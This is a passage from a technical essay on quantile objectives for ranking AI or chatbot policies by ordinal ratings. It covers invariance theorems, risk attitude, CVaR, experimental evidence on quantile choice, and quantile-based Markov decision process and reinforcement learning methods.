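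Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023), in *One axiom to rule them all*, found that a slightly stronger invariance condition makes the other two properties unnecessary. They require the rule to commute with every continuous function that never decreases. Such a function may have flat stretches, so it can merge neighbouring categories as well as relabel them. The strange rule does not meet this condition. If we count every 4 as a 3, the policy with three ratings now uses only 2 and 3, so the rule gives it a 3. But the rule gave the original policy a 2, which the merger leaves unchanged, so the condition requires the merged policy to get a 2 as well.

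The whole theorem has a short proof for a scale of 1 to 5. The proof starts with any rule that returns a category for each distribution and commutes with all relabellings and mergers.

For any threshold k, we can turn every category below k into a 1 and every other category into a 5. The merged distribution has only two outcomes, so P(R ≥ k) describes it fully. Since the rule commutes with the merger, it returns a 5 for the merged distribution exactly when it returns k or better for the original. We call a probability p sufficient if the rule returns a 5 for a policy that earns a 5 with probability p and a 1 otherwise. The rule therefore returns k or better exactly when P(R ≥ k) is sufficient, and the same probabilities are sufficient for every k.

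If p is sufficient, so is any larger probability p′. For a distribution with P(R ≥ 3) = p and P(R ≥ 2) = p′, the rule returns at least a 3, and therefore at least a 2, so p′ is sufficient. Merging all five categories into one shows that the rule returns 5 for a sure 5 and 1 for a sure 1, so a probability of 1 is sufficient and a probability of 0 is not. A cutoff, which we can write as 1 − α, therefore separates the sufficient probabilities from the insufficient ones. The rule returns the highest category that the policy reaches with a sufficient probability. This category is the α-quantile, specifically the right quantile if the cutoff itself is sufficient and the left quantile otherwise.

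Fadina and colleagues prove the result for a much larger domain, which includes every bounded distribution on the real line. They first show that the value can't fall in a gap. Suppose a distribution puts no probability between a and b. A continuous increasing function can move every point between a and b down and leave all other points fixed. This relabelling doesn't change the distribution, so its value can't change either, but a value between a and b would have to move. This rules out the mean. For example, a policy that earns a 1 or a 5 with equal probability has a mean of 3. If we relabel 3 as 2 and keep 1 and 5 fixed, the policy's ratings don't change and its mean is still 3, whereas invariance would require it to be 2.

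Since a distribution's value cannot lie in a gap, it must be one of the distribution's quantiles, though the level may differ between distributions. Let p be the value that the rule gives to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Applying a distribution's quantile function to a uniform random number produces that distribution. If the quantile function is continuous, the rule must commute with it, so the distribution's value is its p-quantile. If a continuous distribution has gaps, applying its cumulative distribution function turns it into the uniform distribution, which again fixes the level at p.

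Rating distributions have both gaps and lumps of probability, so the proof needs a further step to cover them. Fadina and colleagues collapse everything below a gap to one point and everything above it to another. A continuous distribution with a gap at the same cumulative probability collapses to the same two-point distribution. If the rule gave the original distributions values on opposite sides of the gap, it would have to give that two-point distribution two different values. The proof ends by mapping unbounded distributions into a bounded interval.

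The condition can't be extended to every increasing function, including those with jumps, because no rule would satisfy it. Suppose a rule gives the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 a value of 0.5. Consider two functions that return only 0 or 1, where the first returns 1 for outcomes of at least 0.5 and the second returns 1 only for outcomes above 0.5. A uniform random number has no chance of being exactly 0.5, so both functions produce the same distribution, with half the probability on 0 and half on 1. But to commute with both functions, the rule would have to give that distribution a value of 1 and also a value of 0. The same conflict arises for any other value if the jumps are placed there.

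Left quantiles commute with all increasing functions that are continuous from the left, and right quantiles with those continuous from the right. Manski stated his invariance result for any strictly increasing relabelling, which is slightly too broad on a continuous scale because such a relabelling may lack the required continuity. This problem doesn't arise on a five-point scale, because some continuous increasing function passes through any increasing list of five labels.

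### Reversed scales and the median

A developer might record harm instead of quality, so that 5 becomes the worst rating. Reversing the scale turns a low quantile into a high one. If we replace each of A's ratings x with 6 − x, the 0.1-quantile is 2, which corresponds to an original rating of 4, A's 0.9-quantile. Switching from rewards to losses therefore requires changing α to 1 − α, which leaves only α = 0.5 unchanged.

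Fadina and colleagues prove that, for distributions without gaps, the median is the only rule that commutes with all continuous functions that either never decrease or never increase. With gaps, a single-valued median can fail to commute. For example, the policy that earns a 2 or a 4 with equal probability has a left median of 2 both before and after the reversal, but the second 2 stands for an original 4. For general distributions, they therefore use the median interval, here everything from 2 to 4, and prove that it is the smallest interval-valued rule that commutes with the same functions. A and B each have a single median, which refers to the same category before and after the reversal.

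### What "unique" covers

These theorems do not show that quantiles are the only way to rank policies without using category spacing. They apply to rules that return a point on the outcome scale, since otherwise there would be no value to relabel. A ranking needn't come with such values, and Fadina and colleagues prove a separate theorem for rankings. It assumes that every gamble has a certainty equivalent, meaning a sure outcome that is exactly as good as the gamble. If a preference has certainty equivalents, depends only on the distributions, and never reverses when the same continuous increasing function transforms both gambles, then it ranks gambles by some quantile. (The theorem also admits indifference among all gambles and a preference for lower quantiles over higher ones.)

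The acceptance probability has no certainty equivalents. Policy B has a 0.75 chance of a rating of 3 or better. A sure 3, 4 or 5 has an acceptance probability of 1 and a sure 1 or 2 has a probability of 0, so no sure rating matches B's 0.75. The acceptance probability still ranks policy A above B, 0.95 to 0.75, however we space the labels.

That holds as long as the cutoff stays attached to the same category, as it does in Manski's utility mass model. If a developer subtracted 1 from every rating but kept 3 as the pass mark, a response would need an original rating of 4 to pass, and B would overtake A by 0.60 to 0.30. The theorem about rankings transforms only the outcomes, so it doesn't cover a rule that refers to a particular category.

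Some rules that refer to a category do return a point on the scale. In the Λ-quantiles that Bellini and Peri study, the quantile level depends on the outcome. In their example, a risk manager has a reference figure for losses. She uses the 95% quantile of losses if it is at or above the reference figure, the 99% quantile if it is at or below the reference figure, and the reference figure itself if it lies between the two quantiles. This rule assigns a sure loss its own value, so certainty equivalents exist. The ranking is also invariant to relabelling if the reference figure is relabelled along with its category. Quantiles at a fixed level are unique only among rules that depend only on the distribution.

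Bellini and Peri characterize the wider family by a property they call locality, which is weaker than ordinal covariance. Locality means that redistributing probability above the value, or below it, leaves the value unchanged as long as no probability crosses from one side to the other.

### Rostek's axioms and the pivotal event

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) starts from choices alone, whereas Chambers and Fadina et al. start from known distributions. It uses a framework from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person chooses among acts without being given any probabilities, and each act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Rostek's five axioms on choices imply that the person behaves as if maximizing a quantile of a probability distribution.

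Under the central axiom, Pivotal Monotonicity, every act has a pivotal event. Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides policy B's rating. Tickets 1–20 give a 1, tickets 21–25 a 2, tickets 26–40 a 3, tickets 41–60 a 4 and the rest a 5. For someone who maximizes the median, the pivotal event is a ticket from 41 to 60. This person would consider B equally good if we replaced the ratings on tickets 1–40 with any ratings no better than 4, and those on tickets 61–100 with any no worse than 4. In particular, B is as good as a sure 4. But lowering the rating on tickets 41–60 to a 3 makes B worse. For someone who maximizes the 0.1-quantile, the pivotal event is a ticket from 1 to 20.

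The other axioms are less distinctive. Ordering requires consistent comparisons between acts, and Non-degeneracy rules out a person who is indifferent between all acts. Event Continuity requires the states to be finely divisible, so that adding a small enough piece to an event doesn't overturn a strict comparison. Under Comparative Probability, if a person's choices show that they judge one event likelier than another, changing the outcomes outside both events can't strictly reverse that judgement. Without this axiom the person still maximizes a quantile, but the weights they give to events need not add up like probabilities.

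A person who satisfies all five axioms has a unique quantile level. If the level is strictly between 0 and 1, their probabilities are unique too. Only the order of their utilities is determined, which suits outcomes such as Rostek's examples of letter grades and online ratings. The framework requires infinitely many states, but *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* provides axioms for a finite number.

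Savage's usual test barely works on a quantile maximizer, so recovering the probabilities took a new method. In that test, a person chooses between bets on two different events, and the preferred bet is taken to be on the likelier event. Suppose one bet loses with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. The median result of both bets is a win, so someone who maximizes the median is indifferent. Rostek solves this by enlarging both losing events by the same third event. If that event has a probability of 0.25, the chances of losing become 0.55 and 0.45. The medians now differ, so the person's choice shows which of the original losing events they think is more likely.

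At level 0 the pivotal event is always the one with the worst outcome, and at level 1 it is always the one with the best. Rostek treats these extremes as the well-known rules maximin and maximax. Maximin chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is best, and maximax chooses the act whose best possible outcome is best. Maximin picks A, because A never earns a 1, and maximax picks B, the only policy that can earn a 5. Both rules consider only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. Rostek remarks that a maximin agent would never drive a car. If A had a one-in-a-million chance of a 1, maximin would no longer prefer it to B or C, whereas A's 0.01-quantile would still be 2.

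### The level as an attitude to risk

Between those extremes, the choice of α sets how much risk a person accepts. Expected utility theory explains caution by the shape of the utility function. A person is risk-averse if each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last. Ranking by a quantile ignores that shape, so it can't explain caution here, and Manski needed a definition of risk that relabelling also leaves unchanged.

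He calls G riskier than F if F "crosses G from below", meaning that F's cumulative probability is no higher than G's up to some point and no lower from that point on. The riskier policy has more probability at both ends. A's cumulative probabilities at ratings 1 to 4 are 0, 0.05, 0.70 and 1, and B's are 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. A's are lower at 1 and 2 and higher at 3 and 4, so A crosses B from below at 3, and B is riskier. The textbook definition of relative risk wouldn't apply to these two policies because it requires equal means, and whether the means are equal can depend on the labels.

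Manski proved that someone who maximizes the α-quantile weakly prefers the less risky policy when α is at or below the riskier policy's cumulative probability at the crossing, and the riskier policy when α is above it. For A and B, this threshold is 0.40, which is B's cumulative probability at a rating of 3. If α is at most 0.40, B's quantile is at most 3. At every rating below that quantile, B's cumulative probability is less than α and A's is no higher than B's, so A's quantile is at least as high as B's. If α is above 0.40, B's quantile is at least 4. A's cumulative probability at that quantile is also at least α, so A's quantile is no higher than B's.

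The three policies have these quantiles:

| Level α | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| above 0.05, up to 0.09 | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| above 0.09, up to 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 4 | C |
| above 0.20, up to 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |
| above 0.25, up to 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| above 0.40, up to 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 4 | B and C |
| above 0.60, up to 0.70 | 3 | 5 | 4 | B |
| above 0.70 | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |

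A is better than B for α up to 0.25, they tie from there to 0.40, and B is better at every higher level. C falls between them in riskiness, since A crosses C from below and C crosses B from below. So as α rises, the best policy changes from A to C and then to B.

Each entry in the same table is also the policy's certainty equivalent at that level. A developer with α = 0.1 values B the same as a certain rating of 1, while one with α = 0.8 values it the same as a certain 5. The certainty equivalent of C jumps from 1 to 4 as α rises just above 0.09. A small change in α can greatly change how a developer values a policy whose results cluster at two distant ratings.

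Manski notes that this measure of risk attitude is global. Under expected utility, one person can be more cautious than another about small sums and less cautious about large ones. With quantiles, the person with the lower α is at least as cautious in every choice between policies whose distributions cross once. Rostek describes the same attitude as aversion to downside risk. Neither author's theory identifies a risk-neutral level of α. Manski says the median might be a useful convention for risk neutrality in some applications, but he sees no compelling theoretical reason to adopt any such convention.

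The level α can also be interpreted in terms of prediction errors. Suppose someone must predict a policy's reward with a single number, and the penalty is 1 − α for each point of overprediction and α for each point of underprediction. The α-quantile then minimizes the expected penalty. At α = 0.1, predicting a rating one point too high is penalized nine times as heavily as predicting one a point too low. A developer can therefore choose α by deciding how much worse overprediction is than underprediction, without thinking about probabilities. The penalty depends on distances between ratings, but relabelling the scale doesn't change which category is the best prediction.

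### Do people choose by quantiles?

The axioms describe how a consistent quantile maximizer would choose. Whether real people choose this way is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't establish how they ought to choose. *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 61 students at the University of Arizona chose this way.

Each student made 242 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $6 or $10. The riskier one paid $2 or $16 in one round of 121 choices, and $2 or $24 in the other. The probability of the lower prize in each lottery varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each round covered every combination. Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 makes the riskier lottery more attractive to someone who maximizes expected utility, but makes no difference to someone who maximizes a fixed quantile.

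The researchers fitted two models to each student's choices. One assumed that the student maximized the expected value of x^γ, where x is the payoff and γ measures tolerance of risk, and the other that the student maximized a quantile of the payoff. Each model had one parameter to estimate and included random noise in the choices. Expected utility predicted more choices correctly for 40 students and the quantile model for 19, with two ties. With other thresholds for turning predicted probabilities into predicted choices, the quantile model did better for 21 or 25 students. The average difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point. The estimated quantile levels averaged 0.42, and about 80% of them were between 0.3 and 0.6, so few students behaved as if they cared mainly about the worst outcomes.

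Raising the top prize had almost no effect on the estimated quantile levels. The average stayed at 0.38 for women and went from 0.44 to 0.46 for men. But the estimates of γ fell sharply, from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. The expected-utility model would produce a fall in γ for people who respond too little to a bigger prize, and some students may have ignored its size altogether.

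In the second part of the experiment, students chose a rule for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three of the six rules maximized the average of the payoff, its square root or its square. The other three, the quantile rules, maximized the payoff that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Over eight rounds with different prizes, 38% to 56% of students chose a quantile rule. The most popular rules were those that maximized the average payoff and the median payoff.

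De Castro and colleagues classified students by which type of rule they chose in at least five of the eight rounds. This gave 19 quantile maximizers, 29 expected-utility maximizers and 13 students with no clear type. But half the available rules were quantile rules, so a student choosing at random would have a 36% chance of being classified as a quantile maximizer, which is higher than the 31% of students who were. The strictest criterion, seven rounds out of eight, is more informative. Ten students met it for quantile rules and twelve for expected utility, whereas random choice would produce about two of each. A minority of students therefore seem to have had a stable preference for quantile rules, about as many as had one for averages, while most switched between the two types.

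The researchers estimated overall that the quantile model did better for 30–50% of participants, depending on the measure. In the 2022 journal version, de Castro and colleagues give a range of 32–55%. The comparison used only one family of utility functions, and a more flexible one might have fitted better. The researchers also did not test the quantile model against prospect theory, a leading account of how people depart from expected utility, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities.

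## What quantile objectives ignore

A quantile does not depend on how probability is spread above or below it, so a developer who maximizes one may overlook very important differences between reward distributions.

### Rare disasters

At α = 0.1, C scores 4 and A scores 3, although C gives the worst possible answer 9% of the time and A never does. If a 1 means dangerous medical advice, ranking C above A looks absurd. C would still score 4 if all its 1s were 3s, so the objective doesn't reward making those failures milder.

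Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a lower quantile level, but they can't remove it. The level α is the share of outcomes that the developer is prepared to ignore. A developer who can't accept a 9% failure rate needs to set α at 0.09 or lower, and the objective then favors A. According to *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016), Amazon optimizes the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services, on a scale where high numbers are bad. But even at the equivalent level for rewards, α = 0.001, a policy that gives dangerous advice once in 1,100 answers isn't penalized for it.

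Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the bad outcomes instead of stopping at their edge. In terms of quantiles,

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_u du,

which is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to α. The worst 10% of A's outcomes consist of its 2s, with probability 0.05, and enough 3s to make up the other 0.05, so A's CVaR is 2.5. For C they consist of 1s with probability 0.09 and 4s with probability 0.01, which gives (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 4)/0.1 = 1.3.

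| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantile, labels 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CVaR at 0.1, labels 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| CVaR at 0.1, labels 0, 1, 2, 30, 31 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

With equal spacing, CVaR ranks A first, which is probably what a cautious developer wanted. In the last row, a 4 is worth far more than a 3, so the few 4s in C's worst tenth outweigh all its 1s, and C overtakes A. Because the ranking changes with the spacing, CVaR is not ordinally invariant.

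This reversal requires an extreme scale, though. In terms of the gaps between categories, A's CVaR minus C's is 0.9g₁ + 0.4g₂ − 0.1g₃. If the first two gaps are 1, the third must exceed 13 for C's CVaR to be higher, whereas a lowest gap of 2.5 was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B by mean. If one policy's quantile is at least as high as another's at every level up to α, its CVaR at α is also at least as high, however the categories are spaced. This condition holds for A over B at α = 0.1, and for A over C at any α up to 0.09.

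A similar dispute exists in finance over value at risk, which is a quantile of losses. Rostek discusses a well-known 1999 critique by Philippe Artzner and colleagues, who pointed out that value at risk can penalize diversification. Suppose an investor has $100 to lend, and two independent borrowers each have a 9% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. If one borrower gets all the money, the chance of a loss is below 10%, so the value at risk at that level is zero. If each gets $50, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, and the value at risk is $50. An investor minimizing value at risk would therefore put everything into one loan. Minimizing CVaR would instead mean splitting the money, because the average loss in the worst tenth of cases is $90 with one loan and about $54 with two.

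Rostek answers that the critique concerns people who maximize an average and also worry about spread. Such people usually use value at risk to rule out some options, then choose the one with the highest mean from the rest. For ratings, that could mean maximizing the average among policies whose 0.05-quantile is at least 2, a condition that only A meets. Someone who maximizes a quantile instead has no separate preference for diversification, and Rostek concludes that quantile maximization is the wrong tool when the spread of outcomes matters.

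A quantile objective fits better when outcomes are ordered categories. Splitting a loan is attractive because dollars add up, but an answer rated 1 and an answer rated 5 don't add up to two answers rated 3 unless someone has already decided how far apart the categories are.

### Improvements that leave the score unchanged

Suppose further training turns A into policy D, which earns a 2 with probability 0.02, a 3 with probability 0.58 and a 4 with probability 0.40. D is more likely than A to earn at least a 3 and more likely to earn a 4, so it dominates A. Yet the 0.1-quantile and the median are 3 for both policies.

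Manski showed that if one policy dominates another, its α-quantile is strictly higher exactly when its cumulative probability at the other policy's α-quantile is below α. Training would have to cut the probability of a 3 or worse from 70% to less than 10% to raise A's 0.1-quantile from 3 to 4, and any smaller cut would leave the quantile at 3.

Such ties are unusual on a continuous scale. If two cumulative curves are continuous and one lies strictly below the other, the lower curve has the higher quantile at every level. A five-point scale concentrates probability on five values, so ties can cover whole ranges of levels. D has a higher quantile than A only for levels between 0.02 and 0.05 and between 0.60 and 0.70. Those ranges add up to 0.13, which is also D's lead in the mean under equal spacing, because the mean is the average of the quantiles over all levels. At the other 87% of levels,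 the two policies have the same quantile. The discrete scale also hampers training, because a small change to a policy usually leaves its rating quantile unchanged.

Manski thought that the quantile model treats too many distributions as equally good, so he proposed a refinement. The person compares policies at the first quantile level on a list and moves to the next level only to break a tie. B and C, for example, both have a median of 4. If the second level on the list is 0.1, C wins by 4 to 1, but if it is 0.8, B wins by 5 to 4. This lexicographic rule is still invariant to relabelling. If the list is long enough that no two distributions agree at every listed level, a dominant policy always wins outright.

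The refinement breaks the ties but gives the quantile levels a strict order of priority, so a gain of one category at the first level outweighs any loss at the later ones. Someone who compares medians first and 0.1 quantiles second will choose a median of 4 over a median of 3, however much worse the outcomes at the bottom of the distribution are.

Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, suggests another way to break ties among policies with the best quantile: choose the one most likely to exceed it. At α = 0.1, this puts D ahead of A, since D has a 40% chance of exceeding 3 and A has a 30% chance. But this rule would not count an improvement that only turned 2s into 3s.

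Ignoring all but one quantile can be useful. Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, study voting rules and matching procedures that pick the outcome by lottery. One lottery dominates another only if it is at least as good at every quantile level, so dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Comparing lotteries at a single level ranks every pair, though sometimes as a tie.

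In their model, each voter compares lotteries at a personal quantile level. For three candidates and voters with fairly high levels, they construct voting rules under which no voter gains by misreporting and no other lottery would help one voter without hurting another. These rules are not dictatorships. When voters instead compare lotteries by stochastic dominance, a theorem of Allan Gibbard shows that only dictatorships, or lotteries among them, meet both conditions. When everyone's level is close to 1, picking a candidate uniformly at random is usually ideal, because all the voters judge the lottery by its best outcomes and are indifferent to the rest.

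### Mixing in a common outcome

Offer a median maximizer a sure 3 or a gamble that gives a 1 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. The gamble's median is 1, so the person takes the 3. Now add a fair coin. On heads the person gets a 5 regardless, and on tails they get whichever option they chose. Choosing the sure 3 now gives a 3 or a 5 with equal probability, and the median is 3. Choosing the gamble gives a 1 with probability 0.275 and a 5 with probability 0.725, so the median is 5. The person switches to the gamble. (The even split between 3 and 5 is a borderline case, but a coin that lands heads 49% of the time produces the same switch without one.)

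This violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third shouldn't change which is better. The condition is hard to dismiss here, because the choice matters only if the coin lands tails. The 5 from heads is then no longer possible, so it is strange for that 5 to affect the decision.

The switch happens because the level at which a quantile maximizer judges part of a problem depends on what happens in the rest of it. Suppose a person gets the best category with probability λ and otherwise gets the option they chose, which has cumulative distribution F. Below the best category, their overall cumulative probability is (1 − λ)F(t), which reaches α when F(t) reaches α/(1 − λ). With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, that level is 1, so a median maximizer judges the options on the tails branch by their best possible outcomes. If the person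 instead gets the worst category with probability λ, and λ is less than α, the level within the remaining branch is (α − λ)/(1 − λ), which is below α and makes them more cautious.

That is reasonable for some purposes. A manager who wants more than half of all answers to be excellent, and already has half, can take risks with the rest. Manski's conception of rationality also allows it, since he requires only a consistent ordering of distributions that respects dominance. It is harder to defend as a way to judge one answer to one person.

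A rule that satisfies independence and the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions must average some set of utilities. The acceptance probability does this with a utility of 1 for every acceptable category and 0 for the rest. Quantiles satisfy a weaker property than independence. Weng proves that the quantile of a mixture lies between the quantiles of its parts or equals one of them. Choosing between two policies by coin toss therefore cannot give a higher quantile than the better policy gives alone.

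### Many prompts, one number

The coin could also represent a mixture of prompts. Suppose half of a chatbot's prompts ask for poems, which always earn a 5, and the other half are medical questions. For the medical questions, the developer can train the chatbot either to give a safe answer that earns a 3 or to take the same gamble between a 1 and a 5. The median for medical questions alone favors the safe answer, but the pooled median, over all prompts and responses, favors the gamble because the poems score so highly.

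Leqi and Kennedy (2021), in *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes*, make this objection in medicine, where a treatment regime is a rule that assigns treatments to patients according to their characteristics. For two equally large groups with normally distributed outcomes, they derive the pooled median

(σ₁μ₀ + σ₀μ₁) / (σ₀ + σ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the means of groups 0 and 1, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. Each group's mean is weighted by the other group's standard deviation, so a group with widely spread outcomes counts for less.

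Suppose a treatment would raise group 1's mean from 1 to 1.5 and its standard deviation from 1 to 3, while group 0 keeps a standard deviation of 1. If group 0's mean is 0, treating group 1 lowers the pooled median from 0.5 to 0.375. If group 0's mean is 1, treating group 1 raises the pooled median from 1 to 1.125. Whether the treatment improves the pooled median therefore depends on group 0's mean, even though group 1 responds the same way in both cases. Leqi and Kennedy regard this dependence as a form of unfairness. They also warn that the best regime under the pooled median can change when the mix of patients changes, even if every kind of patient responds as before. A chatbot whose users start asking different questions would face the same problem.

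One proposal is to give each group the treatment with the higher median for that group, and to summarize the result by averaging the group medians. For ratings, computing that average again requires assigning numbers to the categories. However, finding the best policy may not require those numbers. If a policy's behavior on each prompt can be chosen independently, one policy can maximize every prompt's median at once. That policy also maximizes the average of the medians under any numbering that preserves the order of the categories.

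The labels start to matter when the developer has to trade off one prompt against another. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that improves its poems may harm its medical answers. The developer then has to decide how many prompts should move from a median of 4 to 5 to make up for one that falls from 2 to 1. The mean depends on the spacing between labels because it involves the same trade-off.

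Taking the median of the per-prompt medians would avoid using numbers, but it discards even more information. It can be 4 even when nearly three quarters of all responses are worse than a 4, because only just over half the responses to just over half the prompts need to score at least 4. The pooled quantile has a plainer meaning. If a regulator requires 90% of a chatbot's answers to meet some standard, the pooled distribution is the right one to use, although it doesn't identify the best answer to each prompt.

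### Plans that change along the way

The same dependence on other branches can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.4, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 0.45 and 5 with probability 0.55.

| | Probability of each rating, seen from the start | Median at the start | Median at the choice |
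|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 3 | 1: 0.40, 3: 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble | 1: 0.40, 2: 0.27, 5: 0.33 | 2 | 5 |

At the start, a median maximizer plans to take the 3. If it doesn't get the 1 and reaches the choice, the gamble has the higher median, so the agent wants to switch, even though the plan was made for this situation. An expected-utility maximizer wouldn't switch, because the 40% chance of a 1 adds the same amount to the value of both plans.

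*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) distinguishes three responses to this inconsistency, following the philosopher Edward McClennen. A consequentialist agent does whatever looks best at each moment. Here it gambles, and so follows a plan whose median was only 2 at the start. A resolute agent commits to the plan that was best at the start and takes the 3. The third approach is to look for a compromise plan that does fairly well when judged at every stage. Gilbert and colleagues choose resoluteness, partly because a consequentialist agent's successive choices can produce a dominated result.

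The economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao changed the preferences instead. They apply the quantile one stage at a time, working backwards, so that the agent's later choices always agree with its earlier plans. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, state the rule as

v = max { u + δ · Q_τ[v′] },

where u is the utility of the current period, v′ is the still uncertain value of the next one, δ is a discount factor and τ is the quantile level. It is the standard equation for planning over time with a quantile in place of the expectation. *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017) recounts their proof that these preferences are dynamically consistent and that the equation has a solution.

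In the example, the rule first values the choice at 5, the median of the gamble. The opening stage then offers a 1 with probability 0.4 and something worth 5 with probability 0.6, so its median value is also 5. The agent plans to gamble and does gamble, but its overall chance of getting a 5 is only 33%, and the median outcome of its plan is 2. If all the chance events happened at once, the agent would compare the same two final distributions and prefer the 3. Consistency over time therefore makes the value of a plan depend on when the uncertainty resolves, as well as on the probabilities of its outcomes.

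Invariance also weakens when rewards arrive in every period, because the equation adds them and the sum depends on the gaps between their values. If the only reward is a single rating at the end, the order of the categories is enough. In economics, where outcomes are already numerical, the rule is attractive instead because it separates attitude to risk, captured by τ, from willingness to shift consumption between periods, which the utility function determines. Standard expected utility ties the two together.

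### Quantiles in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, the usual model for a series of choices, consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. To maximize the expected total reward, an agent can work backwards from the end, and its best action depends only on the current state and the time left. Quantiles need different methods, and the choice of method depends largely on which distribution the quantile summarizes.

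Weng considers processes in which the reward at each step is a category, not a number. Categories can't be added, so Weng counts how often a policy earns each one, giving later steps less weight, and divides by the total to get a distribution. Finding a quantile of this distribution requires only that the categories be ordered. For any given starting state, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

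That policy may not be optimal from a different starting state, however. In Weng's example with three categories, one policy earns the lowest 48% of the time and the highest 52%, while another earns the lowest 38% of the time and the middle one 62%. The first has the higher median. But suppose the agent starts earlier and reaches this state only half the time, otherwise earning the lowest category 60% of the time and the middle one 40%. From that earlier state, the second policy has the higher median.

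To find the best quantile, Weng solves a series of simpler problems, each of which minimizes the share of rewards at or below some category. The method is easy to follow if A, B and C are the only available policies and α = 0.1:

| Category | Smallest share at or below it | Policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.05 | A |
| 3 | 0.09 | C |
| 4 | 0.60 | B |

The share first reaches 0.1 at category 4, so no policy has a 0.1-quantile above 4. C keeps the share of rewards at or below category 3 under 0.1, so its 0.1-quantile is 4. Each row is an ordinary expected-reward problem in which rewards above the category count as 1 and all others count as 0.

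Gilbert and colleagues use the same reduction for the total reward over an episode. Their algorithm picks a candidate total, finds the policy most likely to exceed it, and raises the candidate if that probability is above 1 − α or lowers it otherwise. Each round halves the remaining range, so ten rounds locate the best quantile to within about a thousandth of the original range.

The best policy for a quantile objective may require different actions in the same state, depending on the rewards earned so far. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a risky action has a 0.1 probability of earning 1 and letting the agent continue; otherwise it earns −1 and ends the game. A safe action earns 1 and ends the game. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always playing safe gives a 0.95-quantile of 1, and always taking the risk gives 0.1. Taking the risk once and then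 playing safe gives 1.9, though the agent is in the same state for both choices. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott that optimal policies for CVaR can also depend on past rewards.

*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) gives the example of a physician who chooses a drug regime to maximize the 0.1-quantile of a patient's total improvement, the amount the patient has at least a 90% chance of reaching. Its method works backwards from the end. As Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, it treats the level as a budget to divide among the possible next states. If state i has probability p_i, the agent assigns it a level q_i, subject to

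p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ α,

and tries to make the lowest of the resulting quantiles as high as possible. A state with a level of 1 drops out of the comparison, because the agent has written it off entirely.

With this method, the agent in the earlier two-stage example keeps to its original plan. It writes off the branch that ends in a 1, which uses 0.4 of its budget of 0.5. Dividing the remaining 0.1 by the other branch's probability of 0.6 gives a level of 1/6. At that level the gamble is worth 2 and the sure 3 is worth 3, so it takes the sure 3. A resolute agent can therefore follow its plan by remembering that its level is now 1/6, without having to resist temptation at the choice. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) proves that an agent can carry out an optimal policy for value at risk by tracking its accumulated reward, which determines the current level.

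All these methods assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Gilbert and Weng designed an algorithm that learns by trial and error in problems that end in one of several ranked outcomes. It keeps a guess at the best attainable quantile and rewards the agent for finishing at or above the guess, while Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the best possible chance of doing so. The guess falls if this chance is below 1 − α and rises otherwise. It has to change much more slowly than the Q-learning estimates, because each change in the guess changes the rewards those estimates are based on.

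The algorithm was tested on a model of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a contestant faces up to 15 questions and can walk away with the money won so far. With α = 0.3, its guess settled near the fourth-worst outcome, and the estimated chance of reaching that outcome approached 0.7, as it should.

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measured how quickly an agent learns by adding up, over T episodes, the shortfall between the best possible quantile and the quantile of the policy the agent used. For their algorithm, this total grows roughly with √T, as it does for comparable methods that maximize the mean. But their bound also contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), where H is the number of steps in an episode and κ is a lower limit on the probability mass at the relevant quantiles. With κ = 0.1 and five steps, this factor is 64 million, whereas the bounds for the mean grow only polynomially with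 H. The true difficulty may be much smaller, because this is a worst-case bound and nobody knows whether the exponential growth is necessary.

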